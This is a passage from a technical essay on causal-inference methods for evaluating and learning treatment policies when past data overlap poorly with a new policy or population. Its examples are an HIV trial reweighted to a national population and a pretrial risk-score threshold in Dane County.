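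There may be more to go on than either side suggests, because the position of the cut-off gives some information about past decisions. In the simulation where retargeting did better, decision-makers mostly treated people who would benefit and withheld treatment from those it would harm. They treated half of the people for whom the effect was zero. In the simulation where retargeting did worse because of poor overlap, they treated 96 per cent of people at the best cut-off and usually treated those just below it, whom the treatment harmed. In the simulation that ended in a tie, they were somewhat wrong about where the benefits began. Retargeting therefore worked best when past decisions were already roughly right. A hospital would gain most from a new policy if its doctors had been confidently wrong, but in that case retargeting gives the least weight to the patients whose outcomes could reveal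 the mistake.

### Patients about whom doctors disagreed

Dukes and Vansteelandt see this focus as an advantage. According to Kallus, they argue that overlap weights emphasise patients whose doctors were unsure what to do. If doctors consistently choose one treatment for a certain kind of patient, they argue, it is probably a good one, and persuading them to change may be hopeless anyway. Lu and colleagues argue similarly about medical research in general. They compare the overlap population to the patients a randomised trial would enrol, since a trial is ethical only when it is really uncertain which treatment is better.

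A propensity near 0.5 is imperfect evidence that doctors were uncertain. It can also occur when half the doctors always prescribe a drug and the other half never do, or when a hospital runs short of the drug every other month. These patients still provide good comparisons, even though perhaps no doctor was in doubt about how to treat them. The argument also doesn't justify applying the learned rule to patients on whom doctors agreed. An analyst could apply the rule only to patients like those it was learned from and leave the others to existing practice, but the hospital would then learn nothing about whether its practice for the others was right.

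### Moving only some of the covariates

Overlap weights shift the whole population toward the people for whom treated and untreated groups are easiest to compare. In *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations*, Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2025) shift it only as far as necessary. Their weights give the treated and untreated groups the same average on every covariate. For most covariates, that average must also match the original population's, but for a few that the analyst chooses, it may differ. If the analyst lets it differ for every covariate, the method becomes a version of overlap weighting.

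The estimate still describes the original population if the outcome model is linear and none of the covariates shifted by the weighting changes the size of the treatment effect. Suppose age influences who gets a drug but the drug works equally well at every age. A weighted sample that is younger than the original population then still gives the right average effect, as long as the treated and untreated people in it are equally young. In almost all of 72 simulated settings, at least one of the paper's two automatic methods for choosing the covariates estimated the original population's average effect with less error than overlap weights did.

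Partial retargeting estimates average effects rather than learning policies, and it would be harder to use for policies. A treatment rule should use covariates that change the size of the effect, so the analyst cannot safely let their distributions shift. If one of these covariates also largely determined past treatment, as severity does at the hospital, the method cannot make up for the missing comparisons.

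Barnard and colleagues met a similar difficulty with a trial in Camden, New Jersey, which had tested intensive follow-up for people who often use hospitals. They wanted to predict the programme's effect on readmissions at a Midwestern medical centre. In the trial, 85 per cent of patients were non-white, compared with 14 per cent at the medical centre. They weighted the trial patients to match the medical centre's on the other covariates but left race unconstrained, and the weighted population was still about 80 per cent non-white. The estimates suggested that the programme might increase readmissions, although the intervals included zero. These estimates apply to the medical centre's patients only if the programme's effect does not depend on race, and the trial had few white patients with whom to test that assumption.

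## An HIV trial applied to a national patient population: when the new population differs too

The Camden trial assigned its programme at random but had few patients like most of those at the medical centre. Randomisation creates overlap between a trial's treated and untreated groups because the same lottery applies to everyone who enrols, but it does not determine who enrols. To apply a trial's result to another population, an analyst also needs overlap between that population and the people in the trial.

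Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, reweighted data from a 1990s HIV trial to represent people infected across the United States a decade later.

### The ACTG 320 trial and its target population

HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and serious infections become more likely as their count falls. The ACTG 320 trial enrolled 1,156 people whose counts had fallen to 200 or fewer per cubic millimetre. It randomly assigned 577 of them to three drugs, including the protease inhibitor indinavir, and 579 to two drugs without it. About 6 per cent of the three-drug group progressed to AIDS or died, compared with 11 per cent of the two-drug group. In February 1997, an independent board recommended stopping the trial early.

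The participants had an average age of 39, according to Treatment Action Group's *It's Time to Change the Standard of Care for People with AIDS*. Some 17 per cent were women and 27 per cent were black. Cole and Stuart's target population was the people who, by official estimates, became infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. About 27 per cent of them were women, 45 per cent were black, and a third were under 30.

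To reweight the trial, Cole and Stuart used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a person of a given age, sex and race belonged to the trial. Buchanan, Hudgens and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials*, call this probability the sampling score and liken it to the propensity. If an analyst pools a trial of n₁ people with a separate sample of n₀ people from the target population, Bayes' rule turns the sampling score s(x) into a density ratio:

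r(x) = q(x)/p(x) = (1 − s(x))/s(x) × n₁/n₀

Here p(x) is the density of the covariates in the trial and q(x) is their density in the target population. If sex were the only covariate, each woman in the trial would count as 27/17, or about 1.6 people, and each man as 73/83, or about 0.88. Cole and Stuart divided by s(x) itself, which gives nearly the same relative weights when the trial is much smaller than the target population.

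The table gives the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which people in the two arms progressed to AIDS or died. A value below 1 means the rate was lower in the three-drug arm.

| Population | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.77 |
| Target population, after weighting | 0.57 | 0.33 to 1.00 |

Weighting moved the estimate by only 12 per cent, but the interval now reaches 1, which would mean no effect. The interval is about 1.3 times as wide as before on the logarithmic scale, so the weighted result is about as precise as an unweighted one from a trial of 670 people.

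Reweighting a trial to a new population can also increase its estimated benefits, as it did in *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* (Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues, 2025). The trial had randomised whole communities in Zambia and South Africa. The paper used national surveys to describe urban adults aged 18 to 44 in the provinces where the trial took place, and adjusted for sex, age, education, alcohol use, number of sexual partners and several other covariates. In communities that combined universal testing with treatment under local guidelines, the weighted three-year risk of acquiring HIV was 1.86 percentage points lower than under standard care, with an interval from 0.09 to 3.80. In communities that offered treatment to everyone who tested positive, the reduction was 0.83 points, and the interval included zero.

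### People the trial could not enrol

*Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers’ needs* sets out two assumptions for applying a trial to a new population, beyond those needed within the trial. The first is that trial participants and members of the target population would respond alike if they matched on at least the covariates that change the size of the effect. The second is that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of taking part in the trial.

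ACTG 320 probably violated the second assumption for its 2006 target population. The trial admitted only people with CD4 counts of 200 or below, while most newly infected people have counts well above that. Cole and Stuart weighted the participants to correct for age, sex and race, but weighting could not represent people with a count of 500, because the trial had none. The result applies to such people only if the relative effect of the drugs does not depend on CD4 count, or if it is read as describing what would happen once their counts had fallen.

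Trial eligibility rules often exclude much of the population that the results are meant to apply to. Buchanan and colleagues cite findings that HIV trials would have excluded between 28 and 68 per cent of the women in one large American cohort. For ineligible people, s(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. An analyst can restrict the target population to people who would have been eligible, but this changes the question, as trimming does. Alternatively, the analyst can use an outcome model to extrapolate to ineligible people.

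Whether trial participants are unusual also depends on the target population. The ACTG 320 participants were older than people newly infected in 2006, but Buchanan and colleagues found that the trial had too few patients over 40 compared with two cohorts of people already living with HIV.

### Two ratios in one weight

With observational records, an analyst may face a shortage of treated people and a change of population together. Uehara and colleagues work out how the two combine. They derive an efficiency bound, which is the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator of a policy's value can approach in large samples without assuming a shape for the outcomes. For n_old records and the covariates of n_new people from the new population, the variance is approximately

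(1/n_old) × E[r(x)² w(a, x)² σ²(a, x)] + (1/n_new) × Var[v(z)]

The first average is over the old records and combines r(x), the ratio of new population to old, with w(a, x) = π(a | x)/b(a | x), the ratio of new policy to old, and the noise variance σ²(a, x). In the second term, v(z) is the average outcome the policy would produce for a person with covariates z, so this term reflects the chance variation in which new people were sampled.

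The two ratios are multiplied together and then squared, so the result is especially large for a type of case that was rare in the old records and rarely got the relevant treatment. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 recorded patients were severe cases and doctors treated 2 per cent of them, or 20 people. An analyst wants to evaluate a policy of treating every severe case in a new population where half the patients are severe. The population ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the policy ratio is 1/0.02 = 50, so each of the 20 people has a weight of 250.

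The table shows the noise variance of the part of the policy's value that comes from treating severe cases, in units of σ²/n_old.

| Share of severe cases treated in the records | Severe cases are 10% of new population | Severe cases are 50% of new population |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2% | 5 | 125 |

Either change alone multiplies the variance by 25, and the two together multiply it by 625. The 20 treated patients are as informative about severe cases as before, but their average outcome now makes up half of the policy's estimated value instead of a tenth, so any error in that average affects the estimate five times as much. If one more of them had recovered, the weighted estimate for the new population would be 2.5 percentage points higher.

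A change of population can also reduce the variance. If severe cases made up only 1 per cent of the new population, each treated severe case would have a weight of 5, and the variance would fall from 5 units to 0.05. The analyst therefore has to judge the two kinds of overlap together, by checking whether the new population contains a larger share of the people whose treatment the old records hardly cover.

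Sampling more people from the new population reduces only the second term, which is often already small. Suppose half of the severe patients and 90 per cent of the others would recover under the policy. With the covariates of 1,000 new patients, the second term contributes a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 5.6 percentage points from the 20 treated severe patients.

Uehara and colleagues assume that both ratios, and the analyst's estimates of them, have fixed upper limits. The example satisfies this assumption, with limits of 5 and 50, but the usual normal approximation can still be poor when the result depends so heavily on 20 people. If doctors had treated no severe patients, or if the records contained none, one of the ratios would be infinite and the theory would not apply.

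Their guarantee for policy learning has the same weakness. Regret shrinks in proportion to √(Υ*/n), where n counts the old records and the new people together, and Υ* is the largest efficiency bound of any policy in the class, scaled by n. One policy that relies on badly covered cases is enough to make Υ* large, even if the best policy in the class has ample support. The guarantee also holds only when n is large enough, and the theorem gives no usable figure for how large.

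### A doubly robust estimator for the new population

The estimator that Uehara and colleagues propose first predicts outcomes under the policy for the new people. It then corrects the average with weighted errors from the old records:

V(π) = (1/n_new) Σⱼ Σₐ π(a | zⱼ) m(zⱼ, a) + (1/n_old) Σᵢ r(xᵢ) w(aᵢ, xᵢ) (yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ))

The estimator is consistent if the outcome model m is right or if both ratios are right. This is a weaker guarantee than a randomised trial normally gives, because knowing the assignment probabilities is no longer enough. If the estimate of r(x) and the outcome model are both wrong, the estimator can fail even with trial data. The ordinary doubly robust estimator is less robust because it leaves out r(x) and so relies on the outcome model alone.

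Uehara and colleagues also use cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and applies to each part models fitted on the others. This keeps a flexible model from fitting the noise in the same outcomes it is later used to correct. The estimator can then reach the efficiency bound even if the models converge fairly slowly, as long as the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n.

Surprisingly, Uehara and colleagues show that an estimator that uses the true assignment probabilities can have a larger variance than one that estimates them from the records. Suppose a trial assigns the drug with probability 0.5, but by chance 55 per cent of its severe patients receive it. Dividing their outcomes by 0.5 gives these patients too much total weight, and dividing by the observed 0.55 corrects this. The advantage requires outcomes and probabilities to vary smoothly with the covariates, so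 Uehara and colleagues do not recommend estimating the probabilities in every case.

They tested the estimators on public classification data, including silhouettes of vehicles and types of land in satellite images. The action was a guess at the class, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. Each run used 800 cases, and about 70 per cent of them went into the old records. The probability that a case went there depended on its covariates. The old policy followed a fitted classifier in some cases and guessed at random in the rest. The new policy followed the classifier 90 per cent of the time. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated value over 20 runs.

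| Data | Random choices in the old policy | Doubly robust | Direct method | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 30% | 0.107 | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Satellite images | 60% | 0.096 | 0.134 | 0.093 |
| Satellite images | 100% | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.022 |
| Vehicles | 30% | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.568 |
| Vehicles | 60% | 0.019 | 0.095 | 0.576 |
| Vehicles | 100% | 0.037 | 0.213 | 0.233 |

The doubly robust estimator was best in only three of the six settings, but it was the only one of the three methods that never failed badly. The true value lies between 0 and 1, so always answering 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25. The direct method and weighting each exceeded that in at least one setting. The doubly robust estimator still had large errors on the satellite images, where a squared error of 0.107 means that the estimate was typically off by about 0.33.

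When Uehara and colleagues used the estimators to learn policies, the doubly robust method produced the policies with the highest reward in all six settings. On the satellite images, its policies had rewards of 0.65 to 0.72, compared with 0.47 to 0.66 for the direct method and 0.42 to 0.48 for weighting. However, this comparison used a cruder version of weighting that had squared errors above 1 in every evaluation, so the result does not show that the doubly robust method would beat the better version of weighting.

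The policies in the experiments also overlapped fairly well. The satellite data have six classes, so even when the old policy guessed at random, it picked each action with probability 1/6. The policy ratio therefore could not exceed 5.5, compared with 50 in the example of the severe patients.

### Estimating the population ratio

The cruder version of weighting estimated the densities of the old and new populations separately, then divided the new by the old. Where the old population is sparse, its estimated density is close to zero, so a small error in it causes a large error in the ratio. Suppose a certain kind of patient makes up 30 per cent of the new population but appears three times in 10,000 old records. The estimated ratio is 1,000. With two such patients in the records it would be 1,500, and with four it would be 750.

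With a few well-defined groups, these errors partly cancel out. Whether a group has three patients with a weight of 1,000 each or two with a weight of 1,500 each, it represents 30 per cent of the population, although the result still depends on the outcomes of two or three people. With dozens of covariates there are no such groups to count, and the analyst needs a model to decide which trial patients resemble those in the new population.

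The sampling score is one such model. It avoids estimating either density, but it works poorly when the populations barely overlap. A flexible classifier can then separate old from new people almost perfectly, and the fitted odds (1 − s)/s become enormous for a few old records and nearly zero for the rest. Such clean separation means that hardly any of the old records can represent the new population.

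Uehara and colleagues' better version fits the ratio directly by least squares, with a method that Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama published in 2012. For a candidate ratio r̂, the average squared error over the old population is

½ E_old[(r̂ − r)²] = ½ E_old[r̂²] − E_new[r̂] + constant

The terms that depend on r̂ no longer contain the unknown r, because averaging r̂ × r over the old population is the same as averaging r̂ over the new one. The analyst can therefore estimate the right side from the two samples. But where there are people from the new population and none from the old, raising r̂ lowers the right side without limit. Only a penalty on complicated functions keeps the fitted ratio finite there, so the ratio's size depends on the penalty rather than on any comparison between the populations.

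### Learning for a known population

An analyst who has covariates from the people the policy will serve can learn a policy for them directly. *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the sampling score and an estimator of the same doubly robust form.

Their error bound depends on a sum of squared errors. Each person's prediction error is multiplied by a weight, the odds (1 − s)/s divided by the propensity, before it is squared. A record with a weight of 250 therefore contributes as much as 62,500 records with a weight of 1 and the same prediction error.

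Liu and colleagues assume that everyone in the old records could have belonged to the target population. As they state it, this assumption does not rule out people in the target population who resemble nobody in the records, and the policy's value depends on their outcomes too. An analyst who applies the method also has to check for such people.

They ran a simulation with 512 old records, 2,048 target people and treatment assigned by coin toss. In a second test, they took real covariates from American communities, used New Jersey for the records and the other states as the target, and simulated the treatments and outcomes. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

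| Test | Method | Value of learned policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Direct method | 455.2 | 40.6 |
| Simulation | Weighting | 477.2 | 18.7 |
| Simulation | Doubly robust | 490.2 | 5.5 |
| Communities | Direct method | 47.8 | 13.2 |
| Communities | Weighting | 50.0 | 11.0 |
| Communities | Doubly robust | 60.5 | 0.5 |

In the simulation, the direct method's policies were consistently poor, and their value had a standard deviation of only 0.3 across runs. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor performance to extrapolation. Weighting did better on average, but the value of its policies varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 29.

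In the simulation, the covariates are normally distributed, and Liu and colleagues gave the target population exactly twice the variance of the old one. As with the single covariate considered earlier, the average squared density ratio is then infinite, and so is the efficiency bound. A sample of 512 rarely contains the extreme records that make them infinite, which may be why the doubly robust policies did well anyway. An analyst might still be unable to trust a confidence interval for the value of those policies.

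Sometimes the analyst knows only a summary of the target population, such as the averages and standard deviations in a published table. For this situation, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying Trial-Derived Optimal Treatment Rules for a Target Population*, learn a rule from a single trial. They look for a simple rule that does well across all target populations whose covariate means, variances and correlations fall within set limits.

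### Learning for an unknown population

Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, choose a policy for the worst-case population within a set distance of the recorded one, as Mandal does. Hatt, Tschernutter and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Learning under Sample Selection Bias*, model the difference between the populations using each person's chance of having entered the records. They limit how far that chance could vary and choose a policy for the worst case within those limits. If the limits are right, the policy's value in the target population cannot fall below the guaranteed value.

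Kallus contrasts this pessimistic approach with his own optimistic one, retargeting. Like retargeting, robustness matters mainly when the policy class is restricted, because an overall best policy is best for any mix of people.

Robustness can have drawbacks, as the community clinic from earlier shows. Its patients are 80 per cent mild, 15 per cent moderate and 5 per cent severe, and it must choose between treating everybody and treating nobody. Suppose the clinic wants to guard against changes in its patient population, and considers every population in which no severity level is more than a fixed number of times as common as it is now. Severe patients have the lowest recovery rates under both policies, followed by moderate ones, so the worst population has as many severe patients as the limit allows, and then as many moderate ones.

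| Population | Recovery, treating nobody | Recovery, treating everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 82% | 77% |
| Worst case, up to twice as common | 74% | 74% |
| Worst case, up to three times as common | 66% | 71% |

With a limit of two, the policies tie. With a limit of three, the clinic would treat everybody, which gains 5 percentage points in the worst case and loses 5 if its patients stay the same. If it could treat only moderate and severe patients, that rule would do best in all three rows, and the clinic would not have to give up any performance for robustness.

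Kallus warns that a set of populations large enough to contain the true one with high confidence may be larger than necessary, because a smaller set can still give a valid lower limit on the policy's value. He puts the usual difference in size at about the square root of the number of dimensions. With 100 covariates, an analyst who required the set to contain the true population might make it ten times too large and give up value to guard against populations that will never occur.

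Robustness may also leave the choice of policy unchanged. If preparing for the worst case lowers every policy's estimated value by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. Kallus cites a related classification method that selects exactly the same rule as the ordinary method. He takes Mo, Qi and Liu's experiments as evidence that robustness sometimes improves the chosen policy, and considers it an open question when this happens.

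A little information about the new population can reduce the performance lost by preparing for change. Mo, Qi and Liu use a small calibration sample from the target population to decide how much change to prepare for. When such data exist, Li and colleagues suggest going further by centring the set of possible populations on the new sample instead of the old records.

Learning a rule for the worst-case population does not make up for missing comparisons either, because finding that population means reweighting the records again. If the search may triple any patient's weight, the weight of 250 in the earlier example could become 750, on the same 20 people. When the search limits how much more common any kind of patient can become, it also covers only populations made up of kinds of patients already in the records. A robust rule learned this way from ACTG 320 would account for a population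 that was younger or had more women, but not for patients with a CD4 count of 500.

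## A pretrial risk score: learning when the old rule left no overlap

ACTG 320 enrolled no patients with a CD4 count of 500, so weighting could not make the trial represent them. Records have a similar gap for treatments when past decisions followed a fixed rule, because people of the same kind all received the same treatment. American courts use such rules to help judges decide whom to release before trial. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied one such rule from Dane County, Wisconsin, and looked for changes that would improve it even in the worst case they considered possible.

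### A formula with no exceptions

When someone first appears in court after an arrest, the judge can release them on a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, or demand cash bail. In Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment informs this decision. It is a published formula that uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not their race or gender. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags the risk of a new violent crime based on a point total.

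| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Current violent offence, aged over 20 | 2 |
| Current violent offence, aged 20 or under | 3 |
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 |
| One or two prior violent convictions | 1 |
| Three or more prior violent convictions | 2 |

A flag from the formula automatically leads to a recommendation of cash bail with the strictest supervision, though the judge may ignore the recommendation. The formula flags everyone with 4 points or more, so the propensity of a flag is 0 for people with up to 3 points and 1 for everyone else. Like Ding's earlier example of a cut-off score, the formula satisfies unconfoundedness but leaves no overlap at any total.

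Suppose the county considers raising the threshold from 4 points to 5. An analyst needs to know how people with 4 points behave when the formula does not flag them, but the records contain no unflagged people with 4 points. Inverse propensity weighting would have to divide zero by zero. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* shows that if the analyst sets 0/0 to zero, the estimate counts everyone whose recommendation changes as if they had gone on to commit a violent crime, so the learner keeps the old rule.

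That result depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. If a violent crime is coded as −1 and no violent crime as 0, the same convention treats these people as if none of them had committed one, and the learner favours changing the old rule. For these people, the doubly robust estimator uses only the outcome model's predictions.

More records of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how flagged people with 4 points behave, but even ten times as many would include nobody with 4 points and no flag.

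The appendix also tests plain extrapolation in a simulation. People have a covariate with ten levels, and the old rule treats those in the upper five. The analyst fits a separate logistic regression to each half and uses it to predict outcomes in the other half under the same treatment status. Each regression uses a fourth-degree polynomial, which has five parameters for five observed levels. The learned policies were much worse than the old rule, with samples of 500 to 2,000 people. A fourth-degree polynomial is an unusually risky choice, but the appendix argues that any extrapolation method would choose a policy worse than the old rule under some true outcome function.

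### The best worst case

Ben-Michael and colleagues state an assumption about the outcome function and find every function consistent with both that assumption and the records, rather than picking a single model. They then judge each new rule by the function under which it performs worst.

Let π₀ be the old rule, and let π(x) be 1 if a new rule flags people with covariates x and 0 if it does not. Let m(x, a) be the share of people who commit no violent crime under recommendation a. A flag costs 1 and avoiding a violent crime is worth u, so u is the number of flags that would do as much harm as one violent crime. The improvement over the old rule is

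V(π) − V(π₀) = E[u × (m(x, π(x)) − m(x, π₀(x))) − (π(x) − π₀(x))]

The expression in brackets is zero where the two rules agree. Where they disagree, we can learn m(x, π₀(x)) from the records but not m(x, π(x)), so the improvement has a range of possible values. The method chooses the rule whose lowest possible improvement is highest.

An invented example shows how the answer depends on the assumption. Suppose 94 per cent of unflagged people with 3 points and 93 per cent of flagged people with 4 points commit no violent crime. The county is considering whether to stop flagging people with 4 points. The analyst assumes that the rate among unflagged people changes by at most a fixed amount with each extra point.

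| Largest change per point | Rate at 4 points without a flag | Extra violent crimes per 100 people, worst case | Stop flagging if one crime is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 92% to 96% | 1 | 100 flags |
| 10 percentage points | 84% to 100% | 9 | 11 flags |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 93 | 1.1 flags |

With no limit, hardly any change could pass the test. A strict limit allows a change even when violent crimes weigh heavily, but we cannot confirm from the records that the limit is right, because it concerns people who are not in them.

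With unlimited records, the chosen rule is guaranteed to be at least as good as the old one if the policy class contains the old rule and the true outcome function is among those considered. The old rule's improvement over itself is zero under every outcome function, so the chosen rule's worst-case improvement is at least zero, and its true improvement cannot be lower than that. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this a safety property and point out that it applies only to the goals of whoever set u. A rule that is safe by the county's goals may be worse for the people it flags.

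With limited records, the analyst does not know the recorded rates exactly either. Ben-Michael and colleagues replace them with confidence intervals, which enlarges the set of possible functions and makes the method return to the old rule more often. They chose intervals that all hold at once with 80 per cent probability. The guarantee also gains a margin of error, which shrinks as the number of cases grows. With the study's 1,891 cases and a further 10 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives a margin equivalent to at least 42 extra violent crimes per 100 people. General formulas like this are usually far too cautious, but at this sample size the theorem alone guarantees little.

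### Fewer flags

The data came from an experiment in Dane County. For each case before one judge, researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see the formula's output, and the judge saw it in 948 of 1,891 cases. The experiment did not randomise the recommendation itself, so it created no overlap between flagged and unflagged people with the same points.

The experiment did allow a weaker assumption. By comparing cases with and without the output, Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate how showing it affected violent crime at each point total. They then assumed a limit on how quickly this effect, rather than the crime rate itself, could change from one total to the next. Crime rates may differ a great deal between people with short and long criminal records, even if advice to the judge changes them by similar amounts.

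Each limit is the largest difference in estimated effect between neighbouring totals, multiplied by a safety factor between 1 and 10. The largest difference was 1.6 percentage points among unflagged people and 43.3 among flagged people. With a factor of 3, the effect of an unflagged report can change by at most 4.8 percentage points for each extra point in the total. The limit for flagged reports is 130 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. The analysis could therefore support flagging fewer people, but it provided almost no information about flagging more.

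The recommended threshold depended on how many flags a violent crime was worth. When a violent crime was worth up to 7 flags, the method raised the threshold from 4 to at least 6, even with a safety factor of 10. A threshold of 6 would remove 95 per cent of flags. With a safety factor of 3, the method returned to the old threshold once a violent crime was worth 13 flags.

Such a large change passed the test because showing the judge the formula's output seemed to prevent violent crime only among people with 6 points, the highest total in the data. Among people with 4 points, seeing the output hardly affected the judge's decisions. Among those with 5, it raised the use of cash bail by more than 30 percentage points without meaningfully reducing violent crime.

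Ben-Michael and colleagues also kept the threshold at 4 and changed the points for each risk factor. This requires an assumption about how the factors combine. Anyone with a current violent offence and three violent convictions has at least 4 points, so is always flagged. But some people with only the current violent offence are unflagged, as are some with only the three convictions. If the effects of the factors add up, the analyst can combine evidence from these two groups. Under this assumption, the method gave less weight to current violent offences and prior violent convictions when the harm assigned to a violent crime, relative to a flag, was intermediate. It returned to the original points when that harm was at least 14 times the harm of a flag.

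The evidence for these changes disappears if we allow the effect of one factor to depend on another. The appendix reports that under this weaker assumption, the method could not safely change the points with any reasonable confidence once a violent crime counted for more than one flag. A test for such interactions among flagged people gave a p-value of 0.067, which is some evidence that they exist. For this reason, Ben-Michael and colleagues caution against reading too much into the new points.

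The analysis could not improve the other parts of the system. The scores for missing court and for new crime each have six levels, and only some of those levels occur at any one value of a risk factor. A grid of the two scores determines whether the system recommends cash bail or a signature bond. Too few people had scores near the boundary, where an additive model could have supplied the missing effects. Only three people with a new-crime score of 3 had received a cash bail recommendation. Once the analysis allowed for any sampling error, it left the grid unchanged.

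### The price of a flag

Whether the flag changes depends on u, and Ben-Michael and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers and the communities affected. For comparison, they cite a survey by Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in which half of respondents rated being the victim of an assault as bad as five days to six months in detention. If a flag were as bad as a month of detention, a violent crime would be as bad as 1/6 of a flag to 6 flags, and the flag changes for every value in that range.

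The case for fewer flags relies on treating the flag itself as harmful, but a flag is only advice to the judge. If one flag in three led to an extra month of detention, the range would run from half a flag to 18 flags, and the upper end is high enough for the method to keep the old threshold. An analysis in the appendix counts the judge's decision to require cash bail as the harm, instead of the flag. The analyst must then also assume the worst case for how the judge would respond to a changed recommendation, and the method found no change that it could make safely.

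### Bounds from smoothness

Choosing a safe rule does not require knowing how good it is, and the worst-case values that Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate can be very low. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap*, look for the narrowest possible range for a policy's value. They split the value into the part from people whose treatment under the policy has some support in the records, which the analyst can estimate as usual, and the part from everyone else. For the second part they assume that the average outcome m(x) under the treatment changes by at most L for each unit of distance between covariates. The lowest possible average at an unsupported x is then

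max over supported xⱼ of m(xⱼ) − L × d(x, xⱼ)

where d(x, xⱼ) is the distance between x and xⱼ. The highest possible average is the smallest value of m(xⱼ) + L × d(x, xⱼ).

Suppose a hospital's patients have five levels of severity, each equally common. The hospital has always given a drug to patients at levels 1, 2 and 3, whose recovery rates were 90, 85 and 80 per cent. It has never given the drug to patients at levels 4 and 5, whose recovery rates were 70 and 50 per cent. Its current policy has a value of 75 per cent. The table gives the possible value of treating everybody, for different limits on how much the recovery rate with the drug can change from one level to the next.

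| Limit per level | Recovery with the drug, level 4 | Recovery with the drug, level 5 | Value of treating everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 75% to 85% | 70% to 90% | 80% to 86% |
| 10 points | 70% to 90% | 60% to 100% | 77% to 89% |
| 20 points | 60% to 100% | 40% to 100% | 71% to 91% |
| None | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 51% to 91% |

Treating everybody is certain to do better than the current policy if the limit is no more than about 13 points per level. We know from the records that the limit is at least 5, because recovery fell by 5 points between levels 1 and 2, but it could still be 20. Recovery with the drug might drop sharply at the level where the doctors stopped giving it, which may be why they stopped.

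The bound for level 5 comes directly from level 3 and does not depend on the bound for level 4. Khan and colleagues prove that this holds for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so the analyst can calculate each unsupported person's bound without considering the other unsupported people. With n records, this reduces a calculation that could take on the order of n⁵ steps to one that takes n². If the analyst adds certain other assumptions, such as that outcomes only get worse as severity rises, the bounds for unsupported people can depend on one another.

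With several covariates, the analyst must also decide how to measure distance, for example how many years of age count as much as one level of severity. Khan and colleagues recommend using subject knowledge to choose covariates and a distance for which smoothness is plausible. Their basic result also assumes that the estimates for supported people are accurate in large samples, so in a small study the true value can fall outside the calculated range even if the limit is right.

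Bounds are one of several options when the old policy never took some actions. According to Khan and colleagues, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims showed in 2020 that inverse propensity weighting learns an inferior policy in this situation, and considered two kinds of remedy. One is to restrict which policies the learner can choose. At the hospital, a learner limited to supported actions would have no choices to make, because each level of severity has had only one treatment. The other is to predict the missing outcomes with a model, which works if the model is right. A straight line through the treated recovery rates would predict 75 per cent at level 4 and 70 per cent at level 5, the lowest values that a limit of 5 points allows.

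### When propensities are small but positive

A propensity of 1 per cent can make an estimate nearly useless in a small study, but enough data will fix the problem. Suppose Dane County had withheld the flag at random from 1 per cent of people with 4 points, and 93 per cent of those left unflagged committed no violent crime. Among 1,000 people with 4 points, about ten would be unflagged, and the estimated rate for them would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. Among 100,000, the standard error would be 0.8 percentage points. If the propensity were zero, we could not estimate the rate from any amount of data without an assumption like smoothness.

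Until there are enough data, the learner may choose a poorly supported policy because of a lucky estimate. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, give an example with two policies and 1,000 people where the learner picks the worse, rarely tried policy 36.5 per cent of the time. To address this, they clip the weights, calculating a separate threshold for each policy. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, keep the estimates the same but change how the learner uses them to choose a policy.

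### Pessimistic policy learning

Pessimistic policy learning ranks policies by a lower confidence bound on their value. It chooses the policy with the highest

V̂(π) − R(π)

where V̂(π) is the doubly robust estimate and R(π) is a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty is large when the policy often chooses treatments that had small propensities. Jin and colleagues set it so that, with high probability, no policy's estimate is off by more than its own penalty.

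Let π* be the best policy in the class and π̂ the chosen one. If every error is within its penalty, then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*)

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest penalised estimate. Regret is therefore at most twice the penalty of the best policy, even if the records cover the other policies poorly. An ordinary learner's regret also depends on the error in the estimated value of the policy it chooses.

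In the earlier example, a learner that picked the highest estimate chose one of twenty poorly supported policies over a better one about 97 per cent of the time. Suppose the learner now penalises every estimate by subtracting two standard errors, and the standard error for the better, well-supported policy is 0.01. That policy drops from 0.60 to about 0.58. The others, each worth 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, drop by 0.20, so one of them has to be overestimated by about 0.28 to win. With the penalty, the learner picks the right policy about 95 per cent of the time.

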